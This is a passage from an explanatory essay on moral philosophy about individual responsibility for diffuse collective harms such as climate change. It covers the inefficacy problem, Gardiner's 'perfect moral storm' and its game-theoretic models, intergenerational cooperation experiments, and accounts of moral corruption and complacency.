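# Moral Complacency and Individual Responsibility for Collective Harms

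## What are diffuse harms, and why do individuals seem powerless against them?

Moral philosophers have mostly studied responsibility through cases in which one person's action harms another. Some of the gravest harms do not fit this pattern. Climate change comes from the emissions of billions of people, and no single driver or household seems able to cause it or stop it. Some philosophers conclude that individuals therefore owe very little, since what one person does makes no difference. Others find that conclusion suspiciously convenient. Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher of climate ethics who calls climate change a "perfect moral storm", thinks such problems tempt people to deceive themselves about their duties. This temptation can take the form of moral complacency, which is being content with one's own part in a serious harm without giving it the attention it calls for.

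A commuter drives to work on a day when she could have taken the bus. Her car emits a few kilograms of carbon dioxide, which mixes with emissions from other cars, power stations and farms. Hormio (2017), in *Marginal participation, complicity, and agnotology*, cites an estimate by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that 15 to 40 per cent of emitted carbon dioxide keeps contributing to warming for more than a thousand years. Many of the people who will face the resulting droughts and floods live far away from her or are not yet born. Julia Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, discusses much the same case and finds it hard to believe that any of them would be better off if she had taken the bus.

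A *diffuse harm* is a serious harm that the acts of many people produce together and that is spread across many victims, places or years. Judith Lichtenberg (2010), in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the "New Harms"*, calls environmental harms like climate change "essentially aggregative" because burning a litre of petrol hurts nobody by itself, and the damage depends on what everybody burns. She thinks buying goods made by exploited workers is different, because each act of exploitation is wrong whatever other people do. A commuter who says "my part changes nothing" therefore challenges the main argument against driving, while a shopper who says the same has still not answered the complaint that she took part in a wrong.

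An act *makes a difference* to an outcome if the outcome would have been better or worse without it. The outcome that matters for that plea is harm to people. The commuter's trip obviously changes the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, but it is unclear whether so small a change makes anybody's life worse.

### Three kinds of powerlessness

"There is nothing I can do" can mean several things, and people slide easily from one to another.

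Saying that one person's contribution makes "no difference" may mean that it is too small to matter. Nefsky tests this idea with Derek Parfit's 1984 thought experiment, Drops of Water. Ten thousand men lie in a desert, in agony from thirst. Ten thousand other people each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart that will be driven to the men and its water shared equally among them. If everybody pours, each man gets a pint and his suffering eases. But a single pint gives each man only about a drop, which doesn't seem to change anyone's thirst. The men suffer far less when everybody pours than when nobody does, yet each added pint seems to reduce their suffering by zero, and ten thousand zeros add up to zero. Either some of the pints do reduce the suffering, or the meaning of "no difference" is less clear than it appears.

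The claim that an individual makes no difference may also mean that someone else would do the same thing anyway. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, distinguishes this from the smallness of a contribution, using an example from Bernard Williams. George, a chemist, can take a job in chemical weapons research. He thinks the research should not happen, but he knows that if he refuses, another chemist will take the post. In Venkatesh's version, the other chemist would do equivalent work. George's contribution might advance the weapons considerably, but it makes no difference because the other chemist would make an equivalent one. This is *replacement*, and showing that small contributions add up does not settle what George should do.

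Finally, a person may lack the authority or the coordination to change the rules everybody acts under. An engineer may see that her company's safety procedure is faulty but have no say over it. She is powerless because she lacks authority, not because her contribution is tiny or because someone else would take her place. Dennis Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, a study of failures in large organisations, observes that people who knew about a defect may have had no power to fix it, while those with the power may not have known, though usually they should have.

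Real cases combine the three obstacles. Venkatesh takes up Iris Marion Young's account of the global clothing industry, in which a manufacturer who improved working conditions would lose out to a harsher rival. This is a case of replacement, but the rival can replace the manufacturer largely because no one has bound all the competing firms to a common standard. An enforceable rule for the whole industry would remove both obstacles, but each customer's purchase would be as small as before.

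### Blame, duty and groups

Asking whether the commuter is "responsible" for climate change combines several questions, one of which is purely causal. A kitten that knocks over a vase is causally responsible for the breakage, just as a guest who smashes it on purpose would be, but only the guest deserves blame. Hormio uses this example, from the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, to show that causing something is not enough for moral responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts also require at least that the person could foresee the possible consequences and was free to act otherwise. A commuter who can read about climate change in newspapers and take a bus instead of driving plausibly meets both of these conditions. The causal condition is harder to apply to diffuse harms, since philosophers usually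 read it as requiring some control over the outcome, which she seems to lack.

Moral responsibility can also be backward-looking or forward-looking. *Backward-looking responsibility* concerns who is to blame or accountable for what has happened, while *forward-looking responsibility* is a duty to see that something is done. A person can have one without the other. For example, a stranger who had no part in an accident has a duty to help the victim. The distinction is useful in cases like that of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s, which contributed to three deaths. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and a weak response to accident reports all played a part, and the analysts who reconstructed the events found it hard to blame any one person. But a hospital can decide who must check the next machine without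 first settling who was most at fault for the last one. Hormio warns against separating the two kinds of responsibility too sharply, because investigators usually have to trace what went wrong before anyone can prevent it from happening again.

Responsibility for a diffuse harm may fall on an individual, on an organised body such as a state or a company, or on an *unorganised group*. An organised body has shared goals and some way of reaching decisions, while an unorganised group is a set of people with no shared procedure for deciding or acting together. Kahn adds that the contributors to this kind of harm also lack a "we" intention, the sense of doing something jointly that two friends have when they move a sofa. Our commuter is an individual with a car, a citizen of a state that sets fuel taxes, and one of the world's motorists. Her state can adopt a climate policy and fail to keep to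 it, but the world's motorists have no way to adopt one. This makes it puzzling to say that *they* ought to cut their emissions, even though the world would warm less if they did.

### The inefficacy problem

Nefsky calls this puzzle about individuals the problem of collective impact, or the *inefficacy problem*. It arises when people could avoid or reduce a serious harm if enough of them made a certain choice, such as not driving to work, but one person making that choice does not seem to make a difference.

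1. If enough people stopped doing X, a serious harm would not occur or would be less severe.
2. One person's doing X on one occasion makes no difference to the harm, and has no appreciable chance of making one.
3. If an act makes no difference to a harm, and has no appreciable chance of making one, then refraining from it does nothing to help prevent the harm.
4. The harm gives a person a moral reason to refrain from X only if refraining would do something to help prevent it.
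5. Therefore, the harm gives no individual a moral reason to refrain from X.

The conclusion follows without premise 1, which is included because it makes the conclusion so troubling. The same reasoning applies to every commuter, so each can reach step 5, and together they cause the harm they could have avoided.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject premise 2, 3 or 4. A common reply is to deny premise 2 and hold that each act does make a difference, or at least has a small chance of making a large one. Nefsky favours denying premise 3, on the grounds that an act might make real progress towards preventing a harm without being the act that determines whether the harm occurs. Both replies try to supply an *instrumental reason*, a reason based on what the act may do to bring about or prevent an outcome. Those who deny premise 4 look for other kinds of reasons, such as fairness, integrity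 or a refusal to be complicit.

One can also accept the conclusion, at least for some acts. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's example of a Sunday drive for fun in a gas-guzzling car has become the standard test of how far one can accept it. Hormio notes that some philosophers who deny individual obligations in such cases assign the duty to act on climate change to states alone.

The argument is most difficult for act-consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends entirely on the difference it makes to outcomes. But as Venkatesh points out, most people think both that we ought to join collective efforts to make things better and that whether we ought to do something depends a great deal on whether it would change anything.

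Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, separates the challenge of explaining how driving to work could be *wrong* from the challenge of explaining why there is any point at all in refraining. She considers the second more basic, and it is the one Step 5 expresses. Refuting Step 5 would show that the commuter has some reason to take the bus. Establishing an obligation would need further argument, because a sick child or a two-hour journey might still outweigh that reason.

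Simply telling her to forget her car and put pressure on the government does not help either. Nefsky observes that the same doubt applies to petitions and protests. Thousands of signatures may persuade a minister, but it is hard to believe that any one of them will change the decision.

### Where the worry came from

People worried about distant, shared harms long before climate science. Lichtenberg mentions that in the early 1790s more than 300,000 people in England, out of a population of about 8 million, boycotted sugar to try to abolish the slave trade. The idea that such harms might call for a different kind of ethics is more recent, and Hans Jonas's *Technology and Responsibility* (1973) is an early and sweeping statement of it. Jonas argued that earlier moral codes assumed the effects of an act were close to it in space and time. Modern technology spreads those effects across the globe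 and into the far future, and they accumulate, so that what counts is "the aggregate, not the individual doer or deed". Jonas proposed a new imperative, to act only in ways compatible with the lasting survival of genuine human life. He addressed it to public policy rather than private conduct, which he thought does not operate on the causal scale to which the imperative applies. This comes close to granting the inefficacy argument in the commuter's case, nearly four decades before most of the literature on that case.

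In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson gave the name "the problem of many hands" to the difficulty of holding any one official responsible for a decision to which many contributed. He thought that the usual remedies, based on hierarchical or collective responsibility, distorted the notion of responsibility, and he defended judging each person by what she caused and whether she acted freely and knowingly. In a 2017 restatement, he concedes that even after investigators have given every culpable official a fair share of blame, the harm can be much larger than those faults add up to. To prevent future harm, he proposes appointing particular people to watch for defects in the organisation and to make or recommend changes. That is sensible advice for an oil company or a ministry, but the world's motorists have no one to appoint such people.

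In *Individual Responsibility in a Global Age* (1995), Samuel Scheffler described how people experience their own actions. According to the summary by Peeters, De Smet and Sterckx in *Individual agency and responsibility in mitigating climate change*, he observed that people tend to experience their acts as weightier than their omissions, near effects as weightier than remote ones, and what they do alone as weightier than what they do as part of a group. Emissions from a car tend to feel less weighty because their effects are remote and the driver contributes to them as part of a group. This psychological claim could explain why the commuter feels innocent, but it doesn't show that she is.

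Lichtenberg built on Scheffler when she named the "New Harms", in which an ordinary act makes at most a causal contribution to a large overall effect. Her main concern is how demanding it is to avoid them. Not harming others used to look easy, since it meant not killing or robbing anyone, and philosophers contrasted it with the open-ended burden of helping the poor. Once heating a house or buying a phone may contribute to harm, the contrast weakens, and avoiding harm can dominate a person's life as much as charity can. She grants that a person may well do more good by giving $100 to Oxfam than by making $100 worth of cuts to her carbon emissions, but denies that only efficacy matters. She is less hopeful about motivation, because people who contribute to the New Harms see no immediate effect of their actions. They are therefore likely to feel no guilt or regret, which makes it harder for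 them to change their habits.

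## Why does Gardiner call climate change a perfect moral storm?

Lichtenberg's doubts about motivation concern individuals, who cannot see how their habits affect others. Gardiner has a similar worry about whole societies. Governments have known the basic science of climate change for decades, and hardly anyone openly defends ruining the climate for later generations, yet emissions have risen for most of that time. Gardiner (2006), in *A Perfect Moral Storm*, argued that better moral theory would not be enough to change this. Even if philosophers worked out how much each country may emit, people might still fail to act on the answer, because the structure of the problem makes it hard to do the right thing and easy to avoid thinking about it.

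Gardiner takes the name from Sebastian Junger's book *The Perfect Storm*, about a fishing boat caught in three violent storms at once. Gardiner calls a storm "perfect" when separate harmful factors converge and the combination is likely to end very badly. In a perfect moral storm, those factors threaten our ability to behave ethically. The 2006 paper describes a global, an intergenerational and a theoretical storm. Gardiner's 2011 book, also called *A Perfect Moral Storm*, adds an ecological one.

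The global and intergenerational storms come from the same three features of climate change, which Gardiner considers across space and then across time.

| Feature | Across space | Across time |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersion of causes and effects | Emissions from one country change the climate everywhere | Emissions go on doing damage long after the emitters have died |
| Fragmentation of agency | Many states and billions of people act separately | Generations far apart in time can never act together |
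| Institutional inadequacy | No world body can enforce limits on states | Governments answer to people alive now |

### The global storm

Economists and scholars of international relations usually describe climate change as a *prisoner's dilemma*, or as a tragedy of the commons, which is a prisoner's dilemma over a shared resource such as the atmosphere. Gardiner states the dilemma as two conditions:

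- (PD1) Each agent prefers the outcome in which everyone restricts pollution to the outcome in which no one does.
- (PD2) When each agent has the power to decide for itself, it prefers not to restrict its own pollution, whatever the others do.

Suppose there are only two countries, X and Y. A country that pollutes gains cheap energy worth 3 but does damage worth 2 to itself and 2 to the other country. The first number in each cell is X's payoff and the second is Y's.

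| | Y restricts | Y pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| X restricts | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| X pollutes | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If Y restricts, X gets 1 by polluting and 0 by restricting. If Y pollutes, X loses 1 by polluting and 2 by restricting. X therefore does better by polluting in either case, and so does Y, which is what PD2 requires. But when both pollute, each gets −1, although each would have got 0 if both had restricted.

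Countries can solve this problem by agreeing to fine polluters. With a fine of 2, a country that pollutes alone gets −1 instead of 1. If both pollute, each gets −3, but would have got −2 by restricting. Restricting is now the better choice whatever the other country does. Garrett Hardin, the ecologist who made the tragedy of the commons famous, called this "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". Countries that deal with each other year after year may not need the fine. If Y will restrict only as long as X does, X can gain 1 by cheating this year but will lose 1 every year after.

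X pollutes because it profits from doing so, even though its pollution plainly hurts Y. The commuter's problem is somewhat different, because her trip seems to change nothing for anyone.

Gardiner finds the diagnosis rather encouraging, because countries also trade with each other and negotiate over security, which gives them ways to reward and punish each other. If the dilemma were the whole problem, they would lack only a system of enforcement, and each would have a selfish reason to help build one. In practice, several things make this harder. A government that doesn't know how badly warming will hurt its own country may doubt PD1, or hope to come out ahead of its rivals. Fossil fuels support whole economies, so deep cuts threaten powerful interests, and people can picture what they would lose by changing more easily than what they would lose by doing nothing. The poorer countries are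 likely to suffer most although they have emitted least, and they can do little to hold the richer ones to account. The table leaves out this unfairness, because in it X and Y suffer equally from pollution.

### The intergenerational storm

The standard analysis also assumes that each country represents the interests of all its citizens, including those not yet born. Gardiner thinks this hides the worse problem, which is that governments may favour people alive now, who get the cheap energy, over later generations, who will suffer much of the damage.

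How much of the harm comes later depends on how long carbon dioxide stays in the air. Gardiner relied on 2005 forecasts by the geoscientist David Archer, who expected 17 to 33 per cent of the carbon from fossil fuels to remain in the atmosphere after a thousand years, 10 to 15 per cent after ten thousand, and 7 per cent after a hundred thousand. The later estimate that Hormio cites from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is similar, so this part of the argument has held up well.

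Gardiner's claim about future warming also needs correcting. He wrote that by 2000 the world had already committed itself to at least another 0.5°C of warming, on top of the 0.6°C it had seen. Estimates of that kind usually assume that the concentration of greenhouse gases stays constant. But if people stopped emitting carbon dioxide altogether, the oceans and land would keep absorbing some of what is already in the air. The Panel's 2021 assessment therefore projected that temperatures would stay roughly level for decades after emissions reach net zero, though the sea would keep rising for centuries. The conflict between generations is milder than Gardiner's paper suggests, because people alive now would enjoy some of the benefit of rapid cuts. Still, most of the people who will live with the warming have not been born and cannot object.

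The long delay also weakens people's motivation to act, because they find it hard to connect floods today with fuel burned decades ago. By the time the damage is obvious, much of it is hard to reverse. Politicians who must win an election in four years also get little credit for preventing a disaster eighty years away.

To show what is distinctive about this situation, Gardiner imagines generations that never overlap, and calls the result the *Pure Intergenerational Problem*. Its conditions resemble those of the prisoner's dilemma:

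- (PIP1) Almost every generation prefers the outcome in which all generations restrict pollution to the outcome in which all of them overpollute.
- (PIP2) When each generation has the power to decide for itself, it prefers to overpollute, whatever the others do.

Take a chain of three generations, A, B and C. Overpolluting earns a generation 3 and costs each later generation 4.

| | A gets | B gets | C gets |
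|---|---|---|---|
| All restrict | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All overpollute | 3 | −1 | −5 |
| Only A restricts | 0 | 3 | −1 |

Generations B and C would both prefer that everyone restrict pollution, but A would not. A has no predecessors whose pollution could harm it, so it does best by overpolluting, which is why PIP1 includes the word "almost". Each generation also gains 3 by overpolluting regardless of what the others do, so PIP2 holds.

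The remedies that worked for X and Y do not work for A, B and C. A fine of 4 would turn A's profit into a loss, but B cannot collect it because A is dead before B arrives. B cannot retaliate either, because if B pollutes in response, the harm falls on C. No treaty can help A and C, who will never exist at the same time. B might have joined a scheme that A had kept to, but once A has broken it, neither B nor C has that reason to join. Gardiner concludes that calling this an "intergenerational prisoner's dilemma" is a mistake with consequences for policy. X and Y fail to cooperate because nobody has built the right institution, whereas A and B cannot build one together.

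Gardiner calls the power that A holds over B and C the *tyranny of the contemporary*. People alive now can take the benefits and leave the burdens to later generations, who cannot bargain or object. The book's reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* notes that, on this account, democracy is part of the problem, since people vote for politicians who give them what they want now.

It also changes what a successful climate treaty would mean. Suppose X and Y both look after only their living citizens and agree on the emissions cuts that suit those citizens best. This solves their prisoner's dilemma, but Gardiner thinks the cuts would very probably be much smaller than the ones that would be best for all their citizens over time. The two governments could then be pleased with their cooperation even though B and C are hardly better off.

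Gardiner believes something like this has happened. Gardiner (2013) recalls that the United Nations climate convention, which took effect in 1994, committed its members to protect the climate for "present and future generations". By the time he wrote, global emissions were more than 40 per cent above their 1990 level. He calls agreements "shadow solutions" when they honour an ideal in words but deliver little.

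This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because countries stuck in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma would also have produced weak treaties. Kopec (2016), in *Game Theory and the Self-Fulfilling Climate Tragedy*, suggests that the commons model may predict climate negotiations well for reasons other than describing them correctly. Governments that expect everyone else to free-ride may free-ride themselves. We cannot tell from weak treaties alone which of these explanations is right.

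### How delay makes things worse

A generation that does nothing about climate change makes the problem worse for the next one. It adds more carbon dioxide to the air and builds more power stations, roads and factories that depend on fossil fuels, which makes it more expensive for the next generation to switch away from them. The harm is greater when emissions grow each year. Gardiner cites the climate scientist James Hansen's calculation that emissions growing by 2 per cent a year would be 22 per cent higher after ten years and 35 per cent higher after fifteen. Growth has slowed since then, but even flat emissions keep adding to the total in the atmosphere.

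Delay can also create new victims. Suppose that climate change is already going to harm generations A, B and C, and that A could prevent it from harming later generations. If A does nothing, D and E suffer as well. A then fails to help B and C, and also injures D and E, who would otherwise have escaped harm. Many moral views treat injuring someone as worse than failing to help them, an idea that Gardiner credits to the philosopher Henry Shue.

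In the worst case Gardiner describes, A's delay might push the climate past some threshold in D's lifetime, so that D must burn more fossil fuel to survive. If people may sometimes harm innocent others in self-defence, D may be entitled to do this, even though F will suffer for it. F may then have the same excuse for harming H. Gardiner compares the process to an arms race between generations. Things could keep getting worse even if no later generation does anything wrong, and A bears much of the blame for putting its successors in that position. This is only a possibility, and it depends on D having no cleaner way to protect itself.

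### The theoretical and ecological storms

Climate change also raises questions that moral and political theories handle badly, such as how much we should sacrifice to avoid a disaster whose probability nobody knows, what rich countries owe poor ones, and what people owe animals. Even the claim that we harm future people is complicated, because a major change in energy policy affects where people live and whom they meet, and so which children they have. The people born under a bad policy might never have existed under a better one, so it is hard to say that the bad policy left them worse off.

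Gardiner thinks we still have some guidance. We can be fairly sure that it is wrong to impose a catastrophe on later generations for modest benefits to ourselves, such as bigger cars. Working out the details is harder, and clever arguments can mislead people as they try. Some economists, for example, argue that the present generation can act slowly on climate change because economic growth will make future people richer and better able to pay. Gardiner asks whether we can count on growth during a climate catastrophe, and why later people should pay to clean up our mess even if they are rich.

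The theoretical storm may not belong with the others. The *Notre Dame* reviewer doubts that fine philosophical arguments will ever drive political decisions, because politicians "will grab a few arguments that suit their purposes and ignore the rest." If so, gaps in moral theory probably did little to cause the failure to cut emissions. They do give people excuses, which fits Gardiner's larger claim that the storms together leave people open to moral corruption, his term for convenient distortions in how we think about a problem. Paul Wapner, in *Ethics & International Affairs* (2013), objects that Gardiner ties ethics too closely to solving the problem. Wapner sees no practical effort large enough to make the climate safe, and thinks the point of acting well is to respond decently to suffering that we can no longer prevent.

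The ecological storm extends the argument about power beyond human beings. People can pass burdens to animals and the rest of nature, just as the rich can pass them to the poor and the living to the unborn. Nature has even less say in treaties than future people do. Gardiner gave the idea only a couple of pages in the chapter that sets out the storms, and the *Notre Dame* reviewer thought his treatment of nonhuman nature inadequate. The ecological storm has received much less discussion than the others, and the case about individual responsibility does not depend on it.

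### An experiment on cooperating with the future

PIP2 describes generations that care only about themselves. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues tested whether real people do better, using an online game in which small groups acted as generations.

Each generation had five players and a pool of 100 units, and each player could take up to 20. If the group took 50 units or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next generation; otherwise, every later generation got nothing. After each round there was an 80 per cent chance that another generation would follow. Taking more harmed only later groups, not the other four players, so a purely selfish group would have taken everything.

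Most players were not purely selfish. When they decided individually, 68 per cent took their fair share of 10 units or less. The pools still collapsed, because one player can take enough to stop a pool from refilling. If four players take 10 units each and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60 and the next generation gets nothing. Hauser and colleagues started 20 pools, and of the 18 that went on to a second generation, only 4 had refilled. Two were left in the third generation and none in the fourth.

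The experimenters then let each generation vote. Every player proposed an amount, and all five received the median, or middle, proposal. If three players propose 10 and two propose 20, everyone gets 10 and the pool survives. All 20 pools in this version lasted through every generation. The vote restrained the greedy minority. The share of players who chose a sustainable amount also rose to 88 per cent, apparently because a binding vote meant nobody had to worry about holding back while someone else emptied the pool.

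Voting still worked fairly well when the experimenters lowered the safe limit, so that players had to give up more. Each 10-unit reduction made a pool about 15 percentage points less likely to survive. Voting failed in another version, where three players were bound by a vote among themselves and the other two took what they liked. Using the players' choices, Hauser and colleagues simulated 10,000 pools over 15 generations. About 84 percent of the available pools survived under full voting, and 1.5 percent under partial voting. They compare partial voting to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which bound only some countries.

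The main result has held up in a replication. In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 experiments from the two journals, including the one on this game. FORRT, which keeps a public record of replications, lists that replication as a success.

In 2017, experimenters at two German universities tried a version without any central authority. They put 420 students into sequences of four groups of three. Every student in an active group received €10, and the group had to give up €15 between them for the next group to receive anything. Of 17 sequences, 5 reached the second group, 2 the third and none the last. In 18 other sequences, students could pay €1 to take €3 away from a member of their own group. Of these, 10 reached the second group, 5 the third and 3 the last. The students who punished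 gained nothing by it, and more than nine in ten of them cited fairness to later groups. But the cost of the punishments cancelled out the gains in total earnings.

These results support Gardiner on institutions and count against the bleakest reading of PIP2. Most players were willing to sacrifice for strangers who could never repay them. They failed because they had no way to bind the rest of their own generation. That makes the global storm more important than Gardiner's ranking suggests, since a generation that cannot coordinate will fail its successors even if most of its members care about them. The game was also much easier than the real problem. The stakes were small, players knew the exact safe limit, and no industry campaigned to raise it. Above all, the experimenters enforced the vote, whereas no one can enforce a vote among the world's governments.

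### Has Gardiner chosen the right game?

In a symposium on the book, Rory Smead and Ronald Sandler objected to how Gardiner uses game theory. They thought he was looking for a single game that fits climate change as a whole, when it would be more useful to ask which games fit which parts of it. They also wanted more attention to the *stag hunt*. Gardiner (2013) quotes their main points and replies in *Reflecting on A Perfect Moral Storm*.

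In a stag hunt, each hunter can catch a hare alone or join the others to catch a stag. Suppose a hare is worth 1, a share of a stag is worth 3, and hunting stag alone yields 0. Each hunter then does best by hunting whatever the others are hunting, so both patterns are stable. Everybody prefers the stag, but a group can get stuck with hares because no one wants to be first to change. The hunters only have to be confident that the others will turn up, so fines aren't needed. If climate change is like this, governments mostly need to reassure one another, and once they have begun to cooperate, none will be tempted to stop.

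Gardiner replies that he already uses several games, since each storm has its own structure. But a single part of the problem cannot be both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma in the same respect at the same time, so at some point we have to choose between them. We also cannot include every game, because there are at least 144 distinct games with just two players and two options each.

Gardiner questions whether weak climate policy is the hare in the stag hunt. If governments care mainly about people alive now, weak agreements may be the stag, the outcome they most want. Reassuring them would then achieve nothing for later generations. If governments did care properly about the future, they might consider the risk of catastrophe so serious that strong action was the only rational choice whatever other countries did, and that wouldn't be a stag hunt either. Gardiner allows that the game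 might become relevant once the intergenerational storm has been dealt with, but he complains that Smead and Sandler never discuss that storm.

This reply works well for governments, but the pool experiment suggests it works less well for individuals. The rise from 68 to 88 per cent under voting looks like what one would expect from stag hunters, who will hold back if they trust the others to do the same. The remaining players took too much even under voting. The same situation can be a stag hunt for someone who cares about later generations and a Pure Intergenerational Problem for someone who doesn't, so an effective rule has to deal with both kinds of people.

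Another objection is that generations overlap. Grandparents, parents and children are alive together, and the old depend on the young for care and pensions. If B can withhold something that A will need in old age, B has a way to punish A. C can do the same to B, and so on. Overlap also matters in social contract theory, where Joseph Heath notes that the result that no generation invests anything for the next appears only in models where generations don't overlap.

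Gardiner accepts that overlap complicates the picture but denies that it resolves the basic problem. The best argument for his view is the length of the delay. B has a selfish reason to punish A for damage that B will suffer, but not for damage that begins three centuries later, and much of the damage from carbon dioxide comes that late. The chain can still hold if people will punish their contemporaries on behalf of strangers in the future. Some of the German students did so at their own expense, but they rescued only 3 of the 18 sequences.

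### Does cheap clean energy change the argument?

Gardiner assumes that the present generation has to give something up to protect later ones. In 2006 that was hard to dispute. By the mid-2020s, new solar and wind farms could produce electricity more cheaply than new coal or gas plants in much of the world. In the three-generation table, A's gain of 3 stands for everything that fossil fuels offer over the alternatives, so that gain shrinks as the alternatives improve. If it fell below zero, PIP2 would be false, and A would protect B and C out of self-interest.

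Gardiner's book anticipates the objection that a green energy revolution could benefit everyone. According to the blog post *Gardiner on climate ethics and moral corruption*, he regards such a revolution as potentially interesting empirically but largely unimportant ethically, because we would have a duty to address climate change even if doing so made us worse off. This answers anyone who thinks we should act only if it benefits us. But it is a weaker defence of the perfect moral storm, which is mainly an account of why people fail to do their duty, since they are much more likely to do it when it saves them money.

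How much of the account still holds depends on which emissions we mean. Cheap solar power matters most when someone is deciding what to build next. The owner of an existing coal plant has already paid for it and may still profit from running it. Steel, cement and long-distance flights have no equally cheap substitutes. Solar and wind farms also have most of their costs at the start, which is a serious obstacle in countries where loans are expensive. So PIP2 now looks doubtful for much new electricity but still plausible for many of the remaining emissions cuts. Those cuts matter because temperatures level off only when carbon dioxide emissions get close to net zero.

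Switching to clean energy quickly has a separate cost, because replacing power stations, boilers and cars as they wear out may be cheap but scrapping them early is not. A selfish generation with access to cheap clean energy would therefore switch, but at the pace that suited it, and later generations would have to live with what it emitted in the meantime.

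## What is moral complacency?

A generation that switched to clean energy at whatever pace suited it could still be proud of its falling emissions. Gardiner thinks the perfect moral storm makes such self-flattering mistakes very easy. People who leave burdens to others rarely want to admit it, even to themselves, so they are less critical of any argument that would excuse them. Gardiner calls the resulting distortions *moral corruption*, and the 2006 paper lists eight forms of it: distraction, complacency, unreasonable doubt, selective attention, delusion, pandering, false witness and hypocrisy.

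Gardiner includes complacency in this list but does not define it there. Kaas uses "moral complacency" more narrowly, to mean giving up responsibility for decisions people make with AI.

Imagine an energy minister whose country has just signed a weak climate agreement. She is complacent if she thinks the agreement has the problem under control. If she talks about the uncertainties in climate forecasts but never about what climate scientists agree on, her attention is selective. If she demands far more proof from climate forecasts than she ever would from economic ones, her doubt is unreasonable. She is a hypocrite if she makes speeches about our grandchildren while quietly approving coal plants. These habits support one another, because voters who hear only about the uncertainties can easily conclude that they are already doing enough.

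Selective attention is the only form that the paper discusses at any length. Gardiner suspects both politicians and scholars of it. He suggests that the prisoner's dilemma may be a popular model of climate change partly because it hides the conflict between generations, and hiding it suits people alive now. That is possible, but economists also use the model for price wars and arms races, where it hides no such conflict, so habit could explain its popularity just as well.

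### John Dashwood's promise

Gardiner's 2011 book illustrates moral corruption with a scene from Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*. John Dashwood has promised his dying father that he will look after his stepmother and three half-sisters. John has just inherited the family estate, which brings in £4,000 a year, and he decides to give the sisters £1,000 each. His wife Fanny then starts trying to talk him out of it.

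Fanny first objects that the gift would take £3,000 from their little boy, and asks what claim half-sisters can have on John. John cuts the gift to £500 each. She points out that the women already have £10,000 between them, and he considers paying their mother £100 a year instead. Fanny objects that people with annuities live for ever, so John decides that an occasional present of £50 will do. Finally she tells him that his father never meant him to give them money, only to help them move house and send them fish and game in season. John accepts this with relief and concludes that it would be "absolutely unnecessary, if not highly indecorous, to do more".

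John never decides to break his promise. Each time he gives less, he has a respectable reason, and he ends the conversation believing he is about to keep his word. Di Paola (2013), in *Climate Change and Moral Corruption*, quotes the definition of moral corruption that Gardiner's book takes from Kant. It is a tendency to rationalise, in which we question whether a moral claim is valid or strict and adjust it to fit what we already wanted to do, until we no longer respect it.

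Real duties make this easier. John does owe something to his son, and Fanny uses that duty to make keeping the promise look like robbing the child. Gardiner notes that her appeal to the boy presupposes that people have duties to the next generation.

Di Paola doubts that we resemble John. John's promise gave him a clear duty, and Fanny talked him out of it, but no individual has promised to protect people in the far future. The theoretical storm also makes it harder to be sure that anyone is rationalising. Di Paola's practical worry is that if corruption changes what people judge to be right, we can hardly expect them to escape it by relying on that judgement.

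Gardiner replies that governments did promise, in the United Nations climate convention and again in 2009, when they adopted the goal of limiting warming to 2°C. He thinks their duty would be nearly as strong if they had promised nothing. He also thinks that some wrongs are clear despite the theoretical storm.

This is a good answer for governments, but the commuter's case is less clear. If the inefficacy argument is sound, she has no duty to explain away, and the comparison with John fails. We cannot assume that she is rationalising just because the argument's conclusion suits her.

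### Creative myopia

Gardiner later described a kind of rationalising he calls *creative myopia*. An agent gives strong moral reasons for doing something, but those reasons support it only because the agent has already ruled out better options. The agent ruled them out from less important motives, which the same moral reasons condemn.

Suppose a father says he must miss his daughter's school play because he needs the overtime to pay for her education. He means it, and her education matters. But he could raise the money by selling his boat, which he won't consider because he likes sailing. Concern for his daughter favours selling the boat and going to the play.

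Gardiner developed the idea while writing about geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate on a large scale, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Some people argue that we should research it now so that a later generation facing catastrophe can use it. In *Geoengineering and Moral Schizophrenia*, Gardiner complains that arguments from emergency tend to neglect the conditions that would justify geoengineering, such as compensation and proper governance. They also tend to ignore that geoengineering looks necessary largely because governments have not cut emissions enough, even though concern for later generations supports those cuts too. Gardiner adds that the political inertia that blocks emissions cuts would probably also block a fair version of geoengineering. For example, a government that won't pay to protect later generations may also refuse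 to compensate countries whose rainfall it disrupts.

Gardiner's subject is public debate, and he says the main question about moral corruption is "how to fight it, not who to blame for it". When he does judge people, he worries more about the governments and citizens who accept weak arguments than about the scientists who offer them. For the same reason, he is much more interested in John than in Fanny.

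### Complacency as a vice

Weak arguments can circulate in a debate without telling us much about the character of any one person who hears them. Jason Kawall's *On Complacency* (2006) analyses complacency as a personal vice. It has four parts, each of which produces the next:

1. A person culpably overestimates how well she is doing at something.
2. She is therefore more satisfied with herself than she should be.
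3. Her satisfaction weakens her desire to do better, or to keep up what she is already doing, and she feels no strong obligation to do so either.
4. As a result, she does too little, or does enough only for some unrelated reason, such as wanting to impress people.

"Culpably" means that the person had evidence she ought to have noticed and could have drawn the right conclusion from it. This distinguishes complacency from innocent ignorance. Kawall describes a woman who gives large sums to a respected charity, where an employee steals her donations. She mistakenly believes she has helped people, but she had no good reason to suspect the theft. Kawall contrasts her with a man who considers himself "basically a good environmental citizen" but drives an SUV home to a huge house with a three-car garage. He could easily find out how much fuel such a car burns. He need not be smug, and he admits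 that he is no saint.

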